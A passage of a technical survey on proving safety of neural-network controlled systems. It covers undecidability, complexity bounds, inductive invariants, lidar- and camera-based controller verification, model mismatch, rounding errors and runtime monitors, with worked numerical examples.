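If p is not ℓ, these formulas change nothing, so the network can evaluate all the lines at once and add up the changes. If we call a state bad when p is the last line, the loop is safe exactly when the program never stops.

The undecidability result needs only six hidden layers, whole-number weights and a single initial state, so it does not depend on complicated physics or uncertainty about the initial state. According to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020), safety is also undecidable for plants with nonlinear dynamics, whatever the controller.

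Undecidability also implies that some of the safe loops above have no inductive invariant that is a finite union of polyhedra with rational coefficients. A solver can decide whether a given union of this form is inductive and contains no bad state. If every safe loop had such an invariant, an algorithm could check all these unions one by one while running a bounded search for violations with larger and larger k. One of the two searches would always succeed, so the algorithm would decide an undecidable problem. The same argument applies to any other family of candidate invariants that a program can list and check.

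### Restrictions that restore decidability

Limiting the number of steps makes the problem decidable, but it can still be very hard. Bournez and colleagues show that, for loops with four neurons per layer, the problem is NP-complete if the limit is written in unary, so that a limit of k steps has length k. They also show that it is NEXP-complete if the limit is written in binary, where a million steps takes only 20 digits. NEXP-completeness means the problem provably needs exponential time in the worst case.

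Restricting the loop to finitely many states also makes verification decidable. The undecidability proofs rely on unlimited memory, either in unbounded counters or in numbers with unlimited digits. If each state variable has a fixed number of bits, an algorithm can in principle visit every state. But three 16-bit variables give 2⁴⁸ states, about 281 trillion. Rounding a physical plant's state to a grid also changes the model, unless the environment relation includes every next state that the rounding might hide.

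A third possibility is to restrict the dynamics. Bournez and colleagues store a Turing machine's tape in the digits of a number and multiply it by 4 whenever the tape moves, so an error of ε would grow to about 4ᵏε after k steps. A loop that never moves two states farther apart cannot amplify an error this way. Bournez and colleagues believe that verification over bounded time is easier for such loops, but have not proved it.

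These are worst-case results about specially constructed networks. They rule out a method that always works, but a trained controller may still be easy to verify.

### Small leaks

Training usually rewards good average performance, whereas inductiveness is a condition on every state in the candidate. Suppose a network should bring x to 0, but the trained loop computes

x′ = 0.9x + 0.001.

The extra 0.001 hardly affects the average reward, but x now settles at 0.01 instead of 0. The candidate |x| ≤ r is inductive only if 0.9r + 0.001 ≤ r, so r must be at least 0.01. With r = 0.005, the state x = 0.005 moves to 0.0055 and leaves the set.

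Leaks can also occur far from the target, in states that training runs rarely visit. In the noise-free maze experiments by Zhou and Tripakis, eight of the nine controllers kept the object inside the same hand-written box, while the ninth let it out. The user can choose a different box, but its boundary passes through other states, where the controller may also let the object out.

### Precision and dimension

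The verifier's own errors matter more near an equilibrium, the point where the system comes to rest. In the simpler loop x′ = 0.9x, one step from distance r brings the state closer to 0 by 0.1r. Suppose the verifier's bound on the next state can be off by as much as the width of the piece it is analysing. To prove that the state moves closer, the verifier then needs pieces narrower than 0.1r, which is 0.1 at r = 1 but only 0.0001 at r = 0.001. This width shrinks to zero as r does, so no finite number of pieces can cover every state up to 0. A proof of progress therefore usually covers only states outside a small region around the target.

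The number of pieces also grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Covering the range from −r to r with pieces of width 0.1r takes 20 pieces per variable, so two variables need 400 pieces and six need 64 million. Marzari and colleagues note that refinement needs exponentially many verifier calls in the worst case.

The table lists what appear to be the largest control loops with proofs, published in 2025 and 2026, that hold for unlimited time, along with some smaller loops that have larger networks.

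| Work | State variables | Neural network | How the proof became possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harapanahalli and Coogan | 56 | one controller shared by 28 vehicles | trained to keep a chosen polytope invariant |
| Song and colleagues | 6 | existing aircraft controller | learned coordinates, very small invariant |
| Kresse and colleagues | 4 | controller with an exact circuit representation | changes to the controller where necessary |
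| Hosseini and colleagues | 4, plus memory | 32 recurrent units | search from all states and from the initial states |
| Ye and colleagues | 2 | plant model, 3 × 256 neurons | free choice of control |
| Sirman and colleagues | 1 | dosing controller, 128 and 64 neurons | expert proof about the plant |

The result from Hosseini and colleagues is subject to the doubts described earlier about their cart-pole invariants. Alavi and colleagues reached 13,659 state variables, but without a neural controller.

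Network size seems to be less of an obstacle than the number of state variables. In 2024, Zhou and Tripakis checked invariants for networks with two layers of 1,024 neurons, but the systems had only two state variables. Moving from 6 variables to 56 required training the controller for the proof. Marzari and colleagues point out that learned certificates shift the burden to verifying another neural network and add modelling assumptions.

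### Lidar and cameras

A controller that reads a camera or a lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser beams) does not receive the state directly. It computes a = f(o), where o is the observation, so the transition relation also needs a model of which observations can occur in each state.

Lidar has a geometric model if the positions of the walls are known. *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues, 2021) models each of the 1,081 laser rays on a small racing car as the distance from the car to the nearest wall in that direction.

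They avoided a single invariant for the whole track by dividing it into five kinds of segment: straight, left, right, sharp left and sharp right. Each kind has its own controller, an entry region and an exit region. An algorithm proposes boxes for these regions from simulated runs. The proof then has two parts:

1. From anywhere in the entry region, the car reaches the exit region within a bounded number of steps without hitting a wall.
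2. From the exit region of any segment, the car moves directly and safely into the entry region of the next, whichever kind it is.

The proof uses induction over segments rather than individual steps to show that the car safely completes any finite sequence of segments. Over-approximation errors can accumulate within a segment but not from one segment to the next. The proof also covers mistakes by a separate network that chooses which controller to use. It does not cover anything outside the lidar model, such as another car or a ray that reflects off a shiny surface.

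Cameras are harder because no simple formula turns a state into an image. The same position on a runway can produce different images depending on the light, skid marks and painted lines. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) used a second neural network to map states to images.

Their controller steers a taxiing aircraft using 8 × 16 pixel images from a camera on the wing. The team trained an image generator G(z, s) on 10,000 images from a flight simulator. The state s consists of the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading, and the two numbers in z represent other variation in the images. Connecting the generator's output to the controller's input produces one network with four inputs instead of the controller's 128.

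The proof divides the states into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier bounds the steering angle over all states in the cell and all allowed values of z. The tool then finds every cell that the aircraft could enter next. It starts with the aircraft anywhere on the runway and a heading error below 10 degrees, and computes the reachable cells step by step. After 16 seconds, the set of reachable cells stops changing, so it is inductive. It contains only states near the centre line with a small heading error. A separate analysis proves that the aircraft stays on the runway, except when it starts near an edge and points outward. The result for those starting states is inconclusive.

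### What a proof with generated images covers

The guarantee covers only images that the generator can produce. Katz and colleagues also excluded extreme values of z, because these often produced images with visible flaws. The training images came from a 200-metre stretch of one simulated runway, and the team left other weather and times of day to future work.

The generator's coverage was measured by the distance from each training image to the closest image it can produce, where changing one pixel from black to white counts as a distance of 1. Exact matches are not expected, so even a training image may fall outside the proof, but the distances can be used to tell which generator is better. One alternative generator produced only images from between the dashes of the centre line. Such a generator could make a proof easier to find, because the controller would have fewer images to handle,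 but the proof would be less useful.

*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) instead assumes that the camera system estimates the state as x + e, where x is the true state and the error e stays within known bounds. The analysis then doesn't have to model the images or the network that reads them. It covers every image for which the error stays within those bounds, including images that no generator has produced. But the bounds must hold during deployment, and a test set can't guarantee that. The method also covers only a finite time, and the paper leaves generative models to future work.

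Allowing the worst error at every step can also make a proof impossible. Suppose the braking vehicle's speed sensor can be wrong by one unit. At speed 1, the network may receive a reading of 0 and not brake. If the sensor repeats this error forever, the vehicle never stops and will hit the obstacle, however far away it starts. A real sensor might make this mistake only occasionally, but the error bound alone doesn't rule out the mistake at every step. Lin and colleagues similarly note that barrier functions that account for measurement errors may not exist if the error bound is too large.

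### When the model differs from the plant

Even with perfect sensors, the environment relation is usually an approximation. In *Reachability Analysis for Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, Akintunde, Lomuscio and colleagues (2018) model a pendulum whose motion depends on the sine of its angle. They advance the model in steps of 0.05 seconds and replace its nonlinear equations with piecewise-linear approximations so that a solver can handle them. The theorem therefore applies to a model that approximates a real pendulum in both time and dynamics.

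Such choices can change the answer. Sasaki and colleagues' pendulum benchmark, for example, passed or failed depending on how the model treated time.

Hosseini and colleagues note that linear pieces can approximate a nonlinear system to any desired precision. But over unlimited time, small errors can add up, so the environment relation has to include them. Suppose the braking vehicle travels up to δ farther than expected in each step while it is moving. Starting from (10, 4), it may travel 10 + 4δ units before it stops, so it can collide however small δ is. The invariant

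d ≥ v(v + 1)/2 + vδ

restores the proof. A step from v ≥ 1 lowers d by at most v + δ and leaves

d′ ≥ v(v − 1)/2 + (v − 1)δ,

which is the same condition for the new speed. At speed 4, the vehicle now needs a distance of 10 + 4δ.

### Rounding and checkable proofs

Rounding in the controller has the same kind of effect, but the effect is usually much smaller. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 64 products causes an error of at most about 64 · 2⁻²⁴, or 0.000004, times the sum of the products' absolute values. A user can propagate such bounds through the layers and treat the total error as a disturbance to the action.

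Even a tiny error can break an invariant that has no margin. Under x′ = 0.5x + 0.5, the set x ≤ 1 is inductive. If each step can add an error of 0.001, the set is no longer inductive, because x = 1 can lead to 1.001. The slightly larger set x ≤ 1.002 is inductive, since 0.5 · 1.002 + 0.5 + 0.001 = 1.002.

The verifier can make rounding errors of its own and return a bound that is slightly too tight. One remedy is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up. Another is to have the verifier produce a proof that a smaller program can check using exact fractions. Marabou can produce such proofs for UNSAT answers.

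For the braking network, the proof that no input has v ≥ 1 and a > −1 is a single contradiction, because the network's formula gives a = −1 whenever v ≥ 1. In a larger network, the proof contains a similar contradiction for each combination of neuron cases that the solver could not rule out earlier, so it can become very long. Bournez and colleagues show that proving a property for all inputs is coNP-complete, and most computer scientists believe that such problems do not always have short proofs.

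A checkable proof protects against errors in the verifier, but not against a wrong model of the plant.

### Monitoring the assumptions

A runtime monitor can check the model while the system operates by testing at each step whether the environment relation allows the measured change of state. ModelPlex, which Teuber and colleagues use to derive conditions on a network, can also generate such monitors.

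However, the alarm may come too late. Suppose the proof for the braking vehicle assumes δ = 0.1, and the vehicle is at distance 6.3 with speed 3, exactly on the boundary of the invariant. If it travels 3.4 units in the next step instead of at most 3.1, the monitor detects the violation, but the vehicle is now at distance 2.9 with speed 2 and needs 3 units to stop. The monitor is useful here only if the invariant includes enough extra distance for the vehicle to stop in time after at least one step that breaks the assumptions.

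For cameras, a monitor could measure how far each new image is from the closest one the generator can produce, as Katz and colleagues did for their training images. That requires solving an optimisation problem for every image, and even a small distance does not guarantee that the controller reacts the same way to both images.
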